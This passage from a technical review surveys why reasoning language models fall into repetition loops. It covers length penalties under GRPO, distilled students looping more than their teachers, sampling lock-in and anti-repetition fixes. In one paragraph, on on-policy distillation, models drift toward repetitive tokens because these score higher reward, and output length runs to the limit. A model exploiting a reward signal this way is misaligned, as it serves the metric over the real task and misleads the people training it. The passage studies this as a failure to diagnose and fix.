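| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Four of the five runs lost more than 20 points of accuracy. Their outputs still contained hundreds of tokens, but many of the problems needed more reasoning than that. At step 400, outputs were shorter in all five runs and accuracy had barely fallen, so a developer who stopped training there would not have seen the later drop.

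Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers leads to collapse if it varies continuously with length, and that omitting such a term is necessary but not sufficient for stability. Penalties that depend only on whether an output passes a fixed threshold remained largely stable in their tests. The runs in the table are weak evidence that the continuous term causes the collapse, because even if it made no difference, the one run that did not collapse would be among the two without the term 40% of the time. Their explanation also assumes that long wrong answers lose the most reward, but in the formula they print, short wrong answers do.

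Part of Lee and colleagues' analysis holds up regardless. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same number doesn't change the advantages. When all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 0.10, and even a tiny penalty can matter. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so they are wrong to claim that the advantages explode as the lengths become more alike. But a difference of a few tokens can still cause an update as large as one caused by the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

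The same applies when all 16 answers are right and differ only in the brevity bonus. A model that starts at 89% accuracy probably gets many groups entirely right, so the pressure from these groups may have been the stronger of the two. It would also explain why a run with no length term on wrong answers collapsed. DAPO would remove both pressures because it discards groups that are all right or all wrong, and Dr. GRPO computes advantages in a way that would keep small weights small. The experiment tested neither method.

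Lee and colleagues' remedy gives the bonus only to correct answers, measures length against a moving average and weakens the bonus when accuracy falls. On MATH-500, it cut length by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the starting model's.

### Loops without a reward for looping

When a model trained by reinforcement learning loops, the reward is not necessarily the cause. Pipis and colleagues tested student models that had learned by imitating a teacher's outputs. The students looped far more often than the teacher, which suggests imperfect learning. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the smallest looped in 76% of its responses at low temperature and the largest in 37%.

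In one test, the teacher continued a student's response from just before its final loop, also using greedy decoding. The teacher made progress without getting stuck. The preceding text therefore did not force a loop, and the difference was in what each model had learned.

Their path-finding puzzle shows two mechanisms. One is the hedging described earlier, in which a model that can't tell which of the five branches is correct keeps returning to the start. Its accuracy under greedy decoding was 5.5%, well below the 20% it would get by guessing a branch.

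The other mechanism requires no hard choice. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on walks that picked one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, and the errors persisted from visit to visit. It ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. On average, the model went down its most visited branch nearly 12 times, and its accuracy was 44%.

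Temperature helps much more with the second problem than with the first:

| What the model failed to learn | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Average length | Length for a perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which branch is correct | 72% | 67.4 | 24.6 |
| That all branches are equally likely | about 99% | 29.6 | 29.9 |

Randomness can overcome a slight preference among good options, but it can't supply a step the model never learned. In that case, the model escapes the loop but takes longer to succeed. Training on walks that favoured unvisited branches eliminated the second kind of loop, even under greedy decoding.

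These experiments are controlled, but they use small transformers and an artificial task. Pipis and colleagues show that imperfect learning is enough to cause loops, but the reward could still contribute in a run such as DeepSeek's or MiniMax's. The two causes can also combine, since imperfect learning can start a loop and a loss that divides by length then does little to discourage it. Measuring one model's loop rate before and after reinforcement learning, with the same decoding, would show how much the training adds.

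Some rewards do favour loops. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text and receives a reward for each token equal to the teacher's log-probability minus its own. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) found that repetitive tokens received higher rewards than ordinary ones throughout training. They were too rare to have much effect at first, but later the average reward rose sharply and output length jumped towards the limit in all three student-teacher pairs. Repetitive tokens probably score higher because both models assign them probabilities near one, so the reward approaches zero, whereas on ordinary text the average reward is negative whenever the student differs from the teacher. Repetition therefore raises the average reward, as it does with rewards for confidence. Matching the teacher exactly would score just as well, but it is much harder.

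### How a loop locks in

Repetition makes further repetition more likely, which can make loops hard to escape. Pipis and colleagues added looping examples to the training data for their puzzle, at a rate of one in a thousand. The model behaved normally at first, but after it had gone back to the start several times, the probability of doing so again rose towards one. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a similar rise in language models with some parameters removed to save computation.

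The decoding algorithm can turn a very likely repetition into a certain one. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only one token when that token has a probability of at least 0.9. If this holds for every token in a loop, the output can never leave it. For example, if each token in a repeated 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.95, ancestral sampling has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of producing another copy and about a 1 in 28,000 chance of producing ten more, while nucleus sampling is certain to produce them all.

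Chen and Wang measured these probabilities in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using texts repeated up to 200 times. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 100% of the texts became locked under nucleus sampling, and none did under ancestral sampling. A lower temperature makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, applied before the nucleus cut, a token with an original probability of only about 0.82 is certain to be locked. This helps explain why raising the temperature can help, and why it may not once a loop has pushed the probabilities close to one.

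A common countermeasure is to penalise tokens that would extend a repeated string. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a widely used penalty of this kind, stops matching at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so it stays weak in lists and structured data, where loops are most common. Adding a term that counts how often the same continuation has occurred reduced the number of loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and the number of outputs that reached the length limit from 150 to zero. DRY itself lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because it also penalises legitimate repetition.

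Loops coincide with a narrowing of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that some attention heads attend only to the repeated ending. Methods that save memory by keeping only the most attended text can make this worse, since they discard the varied text and keep the repetition. On prompts designed to cause loops, removing the repeated ending from memory cut the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. Smaller models collapsed sooner and more often.

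Recently released models also get stuck in loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models at their default sampling settings. The smallest model looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one list, 41 of the 88 entries were the same constellation, although the numbering continued correctly. A test for exact repeats can miss this kind of loop because the number changes on every line.

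Editing a small set of internal components, just two neurons in one model, reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs on prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits. For some models, random edits of the same size worked about as well, so the effect doesn't always depend on which components are edited. With a higher length limit, the two larger models also failed in another way, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. The model goes on for thousands of tokens, questioning and rephrasing a fact it can't recall. Because the wording keeps changing, neither a penalty on repeated strings nor a rule triggered by 3,000 near-certain tokens would reliably stop it.
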